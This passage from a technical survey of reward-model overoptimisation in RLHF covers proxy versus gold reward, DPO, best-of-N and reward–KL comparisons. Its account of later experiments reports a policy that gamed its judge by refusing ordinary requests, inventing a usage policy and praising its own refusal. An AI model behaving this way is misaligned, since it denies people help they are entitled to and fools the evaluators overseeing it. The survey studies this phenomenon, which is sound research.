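The third comparison varied the KL penalty while holding the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory of the frontier predicts, but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that KL. Penalised runs settled at a smaller divergence, and an unpenalised run stopped at the same divergence had the same gold reward, so the penalty affected gold reward in the same way as early stopping.

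A policy can therefore move closer to the frontier for proxy reward without gaining any true reward. In these runs, all of the extra proxy reward was error. Lambert instead holds that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL but may need more training steps to reach that KL. Gao and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and true reward at a given KL was larger with a penalty, so they left the penalty out of all their other PPO runs.

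Without a KL penalty, nothing in PPO's objective limits divergence, which partly explains why it does worse per nat than best-of-N. The runs also used mostly default settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that the early-stopping result could be particularly sensitive to them. For best-of-N, they calculated the KL with the usual formula, which overstates the divergence when samples repeat, as short answers such as "A sponge" probably did at N = 60,000. The size of the difference between PPO and best-of-N is therefore less certain than its direction.

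### Later experiments with trained policies

Several groups have since repeated the design with open models, and gold reward again rose and then fell. *GRAM-R²* (2025), for example, used PPO to train Llama 3.1 8B against several existing reward models, and gold reward began to fall early in training while proxy reward kept rising.

Fresh labels are one possible remedy. As the policy moves away from the reference, researchers can collect new comparisons on its latest responses and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit. If a and b stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the total distance d, final gold reward rises by:

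b · d · ln k

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round added labels for 1,000 instructions, and most results cover eight random seeds. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round restarted from the reference policy. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, although the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

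The formula assumes that each round continues from the policy produced by the previous round. When Wolf and colleagues did this, fresh labels improved the proxy, but the policy had already lost much of its variety and could not recover from its earlier overoptimisation. Average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored each response from 0 to 9. When the proxies scored responses without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe overoptimisation. Most reached the maximum proxy reward while their gold reward fell. Larger proxies delayed the fall and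 raised the peak gold reward, as in the earlier PPO experiments, but adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy to responses like those in the proxy's training data. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to the reference. The other method avoided overoptimisation at larger divergences. This supports the explanation that gold reward falls when the policy leaves the region where the proxy is accurate, which KL divergence cannot detect because it measures only how far the policy has moved.

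### Training on preferences without a reward model

Overoptimisation does not require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the tilted distribution and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z

The term with Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the policy's log ratio can stand in for the reward. Training adjusts the policy to give the preferred response in each pair the higher log ratio. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons and generates no new responses.

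In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

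The win rate generally rose and then fell as KL increased. With small KL penalties, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in win rate.

The PPO formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms that true reward rises and then falls as KL grows, but does not show that direct methods follow PPO's curve rather than the best-of-N curve. The true reward is also less well defined than in the gold-model design, because people provided the preference labels and GPT-4 made the final judgements. Some of the decline could therefore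 reflect disagreement between the two.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss not determining how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data compare those two twice, with each preferred once. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy also gives those two equal probability. A policy that gives each a probability of one half minimises the loss, but so does one that gives both the same probability close to zero and nearly always returns the third response, which is not in the data. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

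An online version of DPO replaces the fixed dataset with new pairs drawn from the current policy, and uses a proxy to choose between the responses in each pair. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this method for creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured quality by Elo, a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons. Weakening the KL penalty by reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. These runs stayed close to the reference, with smoothed KL estimates of about 0.06 and 0.9 at the two peaks, so we cannot tell from them whether small penalties remain safe at larger divergences.

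The same experiments show that a proxy that is more accurate on fixed data can produce a worse policy. Proxies trained to reason before choosing agreed with the gold model more often than proxies that answered at once. In seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the less accurate proxies reached higher gold ratings. In one setting with a reasoning proxy, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. The two kinds of proxy also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, the result matches the theory in which a proxy can have a small average error on the reference policy's responses but large errors elsewhere.

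### How much preference data supports how much divergence

More preference data should make it safe to optimise a proxy further. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that above this amount, more data raised gold reward. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but repeating 2,000 comparisons four times did not. The fitted constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and no simple law emerged.

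In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. It contains a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and the reference policy takes no account of reward. For any policy with a KL budget of K nats:

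gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof combines two limits. One is the square-root law, which gives σ√(2K). The other comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gives an average reward. The gain therefore cannot exceed Z, the largest advantage over the average among the suitable responses in the data, or zero if none is better than average. For any positive t:

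E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

Since exp(t·E[Z]) is at most E[exp(tZ)], taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, which gives the second limit. Noisy labels do not change this limit, because the argument depends only on how many responses the comparisons cover.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come fairly close to the bound. The developer ranks √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, which takes at most M comparisons. About p√(2M) of these responses suit a given prompt, and the policy gives more probability to the highest-ranked of them. For large budgets the gain is about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√M)}). When data limit the gain, it is smaller than the bound by a factor of about √2, because log √M is half of log M.

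The value of more data rises very slowly. The table shows the KL at which data become the limit, and the largest possible gain from that point on:

| Comparisons (M) | KL limit, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 1 | KL limit, p = 0.001 | Largest gain, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.77σ | 0.8 nats | 1.26σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.69σ | 4.1 nats | 2.87σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.16σ | 6.4 nats | 3.58σ |

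Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). The developer wastes data if the budget grows more slowly than this, and risks overoptimisation if it grows faster. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. For best-of-N, whose KL is roughly log N − 1, this means increasing N in proportion to M. However, p is a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and nobody can calculate it directly from a real dataset.

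The theory supports the first half of the advice better than the second. Its bound flattens at large K but never falls. The proxy in the proof is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward, and optimising the proxy with a larger budget cannot lower either. Gold reward falls only if the proxy is a worse estimate from the same data, as trained reward models evidently are.

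Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all. The researchers trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

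For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. The line in √(log M) explained 98.9 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2 per cent for the largest. Adding enough noise to change about a third of the labels lowered this to between 95 and 96 per cent. The gold rewards were not Gaussian on the four prompts examined, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the assumption that they are.

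These fits are good evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is so close to a straight line in log M that the two never differ by more than about 4 per cent of the total rise. A line in log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels, though statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The number of prompts grew with M, from 2 to 1,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

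Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They tested only best-of-N and the tilted distribution, which they estimated by reweighting 8,192 responses from the reference policy. The fits for the two were almost the same, but PPO usually reaches a far higher KL for the same gain. Wolf and colleagues trained each proxy on at most about 4,000 comparisons, for which the KL limit is 9 nats even with p = 1. Their fourth-round policies were still improving at around 50 nats, so a budget calculated from log M would have stopped PPO much too early.

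### When the gold reward is itself a proxy

A gold model gives consistent labels at low cost, so researchers can change the proxy, the data or the training method while the target stays fixed. The design therefore suits measuring how a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but it does not measure how far those labels depart from what people want. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the definition of a pothole higher than "A sponge".

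Gao and colleagues assumed that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could. In 2026, Liu and colleagues observed this kind of manipulation in an 8-billion-parameter policy. They had trained some of their proxies to imitate the gold model's reasoning, and with these the policies' gold reward kept rising throughout training, which would count as a complete success in the standard design.

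The Llama 3.1 8B policy refused ordinary requests, invented a usage policy that forbade them and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold model gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

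A gold model from the same family as the proxies may also share their preferences. In the creative-writing experiments, the gold model and all the proxies were Qwen3 models, and the gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79 per cent of human-written pairs. Raychev and colleagues used another, much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of proxy. The policies that the gold model rated higher won only 42 of 80 comparisons. They also checked two settings for repetition, and in one of them 94 per cent of the higher-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

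## Experiments that compare training methods at equal divergence

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. Other researchers have compared training methods similarly, by plotting reward or win rate against divergence from the reference policy. They often call the upper edge of a method's points its frontier or Pareto front, but this edge is only the best that the method did in those runs, while the reward–KL frontier itself is the same for every method.

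The policy that maximises PPO's penalised objective lies on the frontier, so if another method's curve lies above PPO's, PPO has not found that policy. This does not follow when the plot shows true reward but PPO optimised a proxy, because the other method may have exploited the proxy's errors less.

### Early comparisons with PPO

The best-known comparison is in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the pairs of responses that DPO learned from. The experiment had 22 runs, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and a target KL between 3 and 12 nats for PPO. The researchers measured reward and KL every 100 steps.

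DPO had the highest reward at every KL. It beat even the PPO runs that received the classifier's score directly, both with a standard implementation and with one that the researchers had tuned further. Those runs did not use a learned reward model, so their lower reward must be due to the optimisation.

DPO and PPO did not optimise quite the same objective in the sentiment test, although Rafailov and colleagues describe them as doing so. The preference labels always favoured the response with the higher classifier score, so they gave no information about the size of the difference. With such labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens, so β does not determine the final policy and the curve depends on when training stops. The result is good evidence that these PPO runs were inefficient, but it covers only one small model and one simple reward.

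DPO lost its lead in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which introduced P3O, a policy-gradient method that learns from the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO had 25 per cent more KL than one version of P3O at the same reward. On dialogue, at both model sizes tested, one version of P3O had higher reward than PPO at the same KL, and the other had higher reward than DPO. However, these comparisons used the proxy reward, which P3O and PPO optimise directly and DPO does not. Equal proxy reward also did not guarantee equal quality, since win rates calculated from it matched GPT-4's judgements only after an adjustment for KL.

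*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps PPO and changes only how it receives the reward. Normally the reward model's score arrives at the last token, and PPO must estimate which earlier tokens contributed to it. Attention-based credit (ABC) divides the score among the tokens in proportion to the attention they receive in the reward model's last layer. If a response scores 6 and one token has 20 per cent of the attention, that token receives 1.2. The token rewards add up to the original score, so the frontier of reward against divergence does not change.

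On film reviews with GPT-2, ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half the steps. Its average reward during training was 8.32, compared with 7.21 for PPO. Chan and colleagues also plotted reward against KL during training, and ABC had the higher reward at almost every KL. PPO's curve was hook-shaped because its KL rose too far and then fell back as training converged.

Since both methods had the same total reward for every response, ABC's higher curve is direct evidence that ordinary PPO was below the frontier. But the plot covers only one penalty coefficient, and the researchers did not search extensively for better PPO settings. The advantage was smaller on summarisation with a 6-billion-parameter model, where the average rewards of 9.18 and 9.03 had overlapping confidence intervals. On dialogue, dividing the score equally among the tokens gave 6.44, close to ABC's 6.55 and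 well above PPO's 5.78, so most of the gain did not depend on the attention weights.

### Training on new or fixed responses

DPO and PPO differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated one difference in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by keeping the loss the same and changing only where the responses came from. They focused on IPO, which pushes the difference between the two responses' log ratios towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The online version generated new pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on the same fixed set.

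A separate gold preference model then compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed strong policy. On all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), online training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL and reached a higher peak. Its lead was largest on summarisation and helpfulness.

The claim that online training dominates offline training is among the more convincing of its kind, because the unequal tuning favoured offline training. Tang and colleagues used a single set of hyperparameters for online training but pooled the results of a sweep for offline training. The gap also persisted with a loss that does not contrast pairs of responses. They expected DPO and similar losses to behave like IPO because *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) had traced win rate against KL for several offline losses and found similar patterns among them.

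The quality and variety of the offline data did not readily explain the gap between online and offline training, and using larger policies did not close it. Offline training improved when the responses in the dataset resembled those of the starting policy. Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but they generated worse responses. A policy can therefore become good at ranking the responses in a dataset without becoming much more likely to produce good ones.

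No general theorem shows that either reinforcement learning or DPO is always better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs small problems in which the models have too few features to represent everything that matters. In one, DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning with a learned reward model improves on it. In another, DPO achieves a higher true reward than reinforcement learning.

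### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Gui and colleagues, who proved that best-of-N has a nearly optimal win rate for its KL, also trained a model to imitate it with a single generation per answer. Their method, called BoNBoN, has four steps:

1. The reference policy generates N responses to each training prompt.
2. A reward model ranks them, and the method keeps the best and the worst.
3. One loss raises the log-probability of the best response, as in supervised fine-tuning.
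4. A second loss, of the IPO type, pushes the gap between the log ratios of the best and worst responses towards a fixed target.

The target follows from the best-of-N weight, N·u^(N−1) at percentile u, which makes the gap between the log ratios of two responses N − 1 times the difference in log u. Averaging this over the best and worst of N draws gives:

target gap = (N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

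For N = 8, this is 18.2 nats. The developer therefore does not have to search for a penalty coefficient, but still has to choose weights for the two losses.

The second loss matches best-of-N only on average. For N = 2, the policy that minimises it is an exponential tilt by percentile, with a win rate of 65.7 per cent at a divergence of 0.15 nats, whereas best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7 per cent at 0.19 nats. The difference is harmless because no policy has a higher win rate than the tilt at the same divergence.

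Neither loss worked well alone. Supervised training on the best responses improved only slightly on the reference policy. The second loss can fall even when the best and worst responses both become less likely, as long as the worst loses more probability. In practice, it moved probability to very long responses, and adding the supervised loss prevented this.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For a given KL or average response length, BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than DPO or IPO, which were run at several values of β. DPO and IPO runs with comparable win rates nearly doubled the length of the responses. BoNBoN still had a higher win rate when the other methods trained on the best and worst of eight responses, so its data alone do not explain the difference.

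The same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results, so the experiment does not test for overoptimisation. Gui and colleagues suggest that the advantage of online training may be artificial, since BoNBoN learns from samples drawn in advance, but they did not compare BoNBoN with PPO or any other online method.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, did compare best-of-N imitation with a policy gradient. BOND estimates a response's percentile by sampling other responses to the same prompt from the reference policy and counting how many have no higher reward. It then minimises a weighted average of two divergences:

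(1 − w) · KL(best-of-N‖policy) + w · KL(policy‖best-of-N)

Reducing the first divergence amounts to supervised training on best-of-N samples, which penalises the policy for giving low probability to responses that best-of-N often returns. Reducing the second amounts to a policy gradient with the logarithm of the percentile as the reward and a penalty coefficient of 1/(N − 1). In a summarisation test with T5 models, weighting the two equally (w = 0.5) kept both low, while training on either one alone did not.

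A large N would require many samples, so BOND builds it up in stages. Taking the best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4, and each further stage squares the effective N if it uses the same N as the policy it starts from. Repeating best-of-2 from each newly trained policy instead doubles it. The practical version, J-BOND, uses an anchor, which is a running average of the policy's weights, and repeats these steps:

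1. Draw one response from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Train the policy on the better of the anchor's two responses.
3. Give the policy's own response a reward of −log 16 if it is worse than both anchor responses and 0 otherwise, and take a policy-gradient step with a KL penalty towards the anchor.
4. Move the anchor slightly towards the new policy, by 2 per cent in the main experiment.

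The value −log 16 makes the reward correct for a median response. A median response is worse than both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log(1/2), the logarithm of its percentile.

On Gemma 7B, J-BOND had a better reward–KL curve than REINFORCE at all four penalty coefficients tested, from 0.001 to 1. REINFORCE is a simpler policy gradient method than PPO, without clipping or a value function. The REINFORCE runs had not reached the reward–KL frontier, because J-BOND beat them while imitating best-of-N, which is itself slightly suboptimal for expected reward.

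It is less clear that imitating best-of-N caused the improvement. When Sessa and colleagues replaced the averaged anchor with one they updated every 50 steps, reward rose just as quickly but KL rose significantly faster. The REINFORCE runs used a fixed reference, so some of J-BOND's lead may come from the averaged anchor. A REINFORCE run with the same anchor would have separated the two effects.

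### Averaging model weights

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined REINFORCE with weight averaging at three stages. First, they trained several policies separately, each with a KL penalty towards a running average of its own weights. They then merged the policies by spherical interpolation, which averages the directions of their changes from the starting model without shrinking the change. Finally, they interpolated between the merged model and the starting model. Varying the mix of the two traces a reward–KL curve without further training, and a point on the curve can serve as the starting model for another round.

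On Gemma 7B, the reward-KL curve after one round of WARP lay above the paths of ordinary REINFORCE runs, and further rounds improved it. The comparison matches KL but not compute, since each round requires several RL runs. It is good evidence that better policies existed at those divergences, but weaker evidence that WARP is the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

Interpolation also has a simple competitor, a system that answers each prompt with the trained policy half of the time and the reference policy otherwise. The expected reward of this random mixture is halfway between those of the two policies, and its KL from the reference is at most half the trained policy's, because KL divergence is convex. The mixture therefore does at least as well as a straight line between the two policies on a reward–KL plot. Weight interpolation needs to beat the mixture to be useful for more than convenience.

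Ramé and colleagues chose REINFORCE because earlier studies had found that it gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than PPO, DPO and IPO. DPO lost to a simple policy gradient method in those studies, although it beat a more complicated one in the sentiment test. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the task and the implementation.

### New algorithms and the same frontier

Some changes of algorithm leave the curve where it was. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, replaced PPO's policy gradient with a method that predicts the value of each possible next token, meaning the penalised reward to expect after choosing it. Under a KL penalty, these values and the optimal policy determine each other:

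value of a token = β · log [π(token)/π_ref(token)] + value of the text so far

The predicted return includes the policy's log ratio, so reducing the squared error between predicted and observed returns changes the policy without a separate policy loss.

Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on summarisation and dialogue with a range of penalty coefficients, then measured reward and KL at the end of each run. The curves of reward against KL were almost the same for the new method and PPO, and the differences appeared to be mostly noise. The default hyperparameters were chosen for PPO, so further tuning might help the new method.

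The agreement is less surprising given their proof that the new method's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO, which also penalises divergence from the previous policy. It shows that a quite different loss can leave the reward-KL curve unchanged, but not that unrelated algorithms will produce the same curve. GPT-4o mini preferred the new method's responses at every coefficient tested, although it judged responses to only 32 prompts per dataset. Policies with the same reward and KL may therefore differ in quality.

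More recently, He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, compared their method, DAR, with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. DAR replaces the policy gradient with weighted supervised training and penalises two divergences:

α · KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_recent)

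Here π_recent is the policy that generated the current batch. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on three datasets, took rewards from a 72-billion-parameter model in the same family, and swept β for each method. They report that DAR has the best reward–KL curve on all three datasets.

However, the KL plotted for DAR combines the policy's divergence from the reference with its divergence from the recent policy. In some other experiments, α, the weight on the reference term, was 0.1. At that value, a policy 20 nats from the reference and 0.1 nats from the recent policy would have a weighted KL of 2.09 nats. The plots therefore do not show that DAR does better at equal divergence from the reference.

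Theory gives no reason to expect that it would. The exact update makes the new policy proportional to π_ref^α · π_recent^(1−α) · exp(A/β), where A is the advantage. If the policy stops changing, π_recent equals π, and solving for π gives:

π is proportional to π_ref · exp(A/(αβ))

This is the ordinary tilted distribution with a penalty coefficient of αβ. The second penalty can make training steadier, but its only long-run effect is to weaken the penalty for diverging from the reference. Using a smaller β with a fixed reference would reach the same high-reward policies, although He and colleagues argue that a fixed reference makes them unreachable.

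DAR did produce higher win rates against the reference policy, averaged over the three tasks:

| Method | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| RLOO | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| GRPO | 85.2% | 75.2% |
| DAR | 92.4% | 82.6% |

The two columns use different judges, and neither compares the methods at equal KL. GRPO and RLOO rank in a different order in each column, so these results do not establish which is better. PPO ranks last in both, but poor settings could also explain its large deficit.

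### What a fair comparison requires

Many of these experiments come from papers that introduce a new method and use PPO or REINFORCE as a baseline, so the results depend as much on the quality of the baseline as on that of the new method. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base model. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

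*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, reports that PPO scored slightly below DPO without special tuning and might improve with more. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one, so tuning PPO takes much more compute. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports strong results for PPO on a range of tasks, including programming competitions, using normalised advantages, large batches and a reference policy updated with a running average. Neither result compares the methods at equal KL. In the second paper, the reference policy moves during training, so the penalty no longer measures divergence from the original model.

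A second difficulty is choosing which points to plot. The PPO run with the hook-shaped path looks worse if the plot includes every checkpoint than if it shows only the final policy. An early checkpoint can understate what a method can achieve, since Ziegler and colleagues' PPO runs came much closer to the frontier with longer training. Comparing endpoints is right for developers who train to convergence, while comparing checkpoints is more relevant to those who stop early. A plot that mixes endpoints for one method with checkpoints for another provides neither comparison.

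The KL measurements also need to be comparable. Researchers estimate a trained policy's KL from samples but usually calculate best-of-N's KL from the formula, which can overstate it. Some researchers divide the KL by the number of tokens, which makes a policy with longer responses look closer to the reference.

Even a correct KL may not reveal large changes in response length, as Gui and colleagues found in their experiments. Suppose the reference policy ends its response after each sentence with probability 0.2, which gives an average of five sentences. Reducing this probability to 0.1 doubles the average to ten but adds only 0.37 nats of KL. If the reward model favours long responses, a policy can raise its reward this way with little increase in KL, so a comparison at equal KL should also report length.

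A reward–KL plot leaves out the compute that best-of-N spends on extra responses for every request. For summarisation, BoNBoN needed eight responses to each of 14,764 prompts, or about 118,000 in total. Best-of-8 generates seven extra responses per request, so it passes that number after about 17,000 requests. Leaving aside the compute for the training steps, imitating best-of-N soon takes less compute than running it for a widely used model, while best-of-N remains attractive for occasional use.

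None of these studies compares carefully tuned versions of PPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and DPO at the same measured KL from a fixed reference, so they do not support the general claim that DPO dominates PPO. They do support the claim that online IPO beats offline IPO, because offline IPO lost despite having the benefit of the sweep. They also support BoNBoN's advantage over DPO and IPO, for the one small model tested. The results in which DPO, ABC, J-BOND and WARP beat policy gradients show that particular policy-gradient runs earned less reward than was achievable at their divergence, but not that a better-tuned policy gradient would also fall short.

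## Diagnosis: why gradient steps add divergence without enough reward

Policy-gradient training changes the policy in many small steps, each of which adds KL divergence as well as reward. A run can fall below the frontier because its steps point in an inefficient direction, because errors in the estimated gradient move the policy without increasing reward, or because it fails to sample the responses that most need reinforcing. Short derivations show that these effects exist, but there is less evidence about their size in language models.

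### Reward and divergence over a small step

Suppose training changes the reference policy's parameters by a small vector δ. Expected reward rises by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of expected reward. KL divergence has no term of this kind, because it is at its minimum of zero at the reference policy. It grows with the square of the step instead:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information matrix:

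F = average, over responses y drawn from the policy, of s(y)s(y)ᵀ

Here s(y) is the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the parameters. The step changes a response's log-probability by about s(y)·δ, so the KL divergence is half the mean squared change in log-probability.

The best step for a budget of K nats maximises g·δ subject to ½δᵀFδ = K. At the maximum, the gradient of the reward is proportional to the gradient of the KL, so g is proportional to Fδ and δ is proportional to F⁻¹g. Scaling the step to use the whole budget gives:

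highest gain = √(2K · gᵀF⁻¹g)

If the policy has a separate parameter for every response, gᵀF⁻¹g is the variance of the reward, σ², and the formula becomes the square-root law, σ√(2K). *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same small-budget formula for the choice of a single token.

### How much a plain gradient step achieves

A plain gradient step moves along g, not F⁻¹g. With the same budget, its gain is √(2K) · gᵀg/√(gᵀFg). Dividing by the highest gain leaves:

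fraction achieved = gᵀg / √(gᵀFg · gᵀF⁻¹g)

Take a policy with two parameters, F = diag(1, 100) and g = (1, 1). Both parameters raise reward at the same rate, but a change to the steep one adds 100 times as much KL as an equal change to the flat one. The fraction is 2/√(101 × 1.01), or about 20 per cent. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the two steps are:

| Direction | Change in flat parameter | Change in steep parameter | Gain in reward |
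|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, g | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Best direction, F⁻¹g | 0.141 | 0.001 | 0.142 |

The steep parameter accounts for 99 per cent of the plain step's KL but only half of its gain. The plain step would need about 25 times as much KL as the best step to achieve the same gain. A smaller learning rate shortens the step without changing its direction, so these proportions stay the same.

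This example is the worst case for its matrix. If the largest eigenvalue of F is κ times the smallest, the fraction is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 20 per cent for κ = 100 and 2 per cent for κ = 10,000. These figures are for invented matrices, not any language model. The largest eigenvalue is easy to bound in practice, since *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that it cannot exceed the average squared length of s(y).

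The direction F⁻¹g is called the natural policy gradient, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to Kakade in 2001. Unlike the plain gradient, it does not depend on how the developer parameterises the policy. In the example, measuring the steep parameter in units one-tenth the size would make F the identity matrix and the plain gradient optimal.

Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed natural-gradient training on the penalised objective when the policy has a separate parameter for every response. With exact gradients, the log-probabilities move in a straight line towards the tilted distribution, apart from a shared constant. A run that starts at the reference policy therefore stays on the frontier throughout. After t steps with learning rate η, it has reached the tilted distribution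 whose penalty coefficient is:

β / (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)

If ηβ is 0.1, for example, ten steps reach the frontier point for a coefficient of 1.54β.

For a large model, the Fisher matrix F is far too big to store, let alone invert. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers have proposed approximations that need less computation. *ISOPO* (2025) rescales each response's gradient by an estimate of how far it would move the policy. *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (2026) reports faster learning than standard methods, but on several simulated control tasks rather than language models.

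Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. When sampling noise dominates, this typical size is roughly proportional to the square root of the parameter's entry in F. In the two-parameter example, Adam would then move in the direction (1, 0.1) and achieve 77 per cent of the highest gain. With exact gradients, it would move in the direction (1, 1) and achieve only 20 per cent of the highest gain. Adam can therefore correct part of the problem, but it cannot correct for interactions between parameters because it treats each one separately.

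### Noise in the gradient

Training estimates g from a batch of B sampled responses, so each step includes a random error. The error averages zero, which means that to first order it adds no expected reward. It still moves the policy, and the KL from a random movement does not average zero. With learning rate η, the expected KL of one step is:

½η² · gᵀFg + ½η² · tr(FC)/B

C is the covariance matrix of the gradient estimate from a single response, and tr(FC) is the sum of the diagonal entries of FC. The first term comes from the true gradient and the second from noise.

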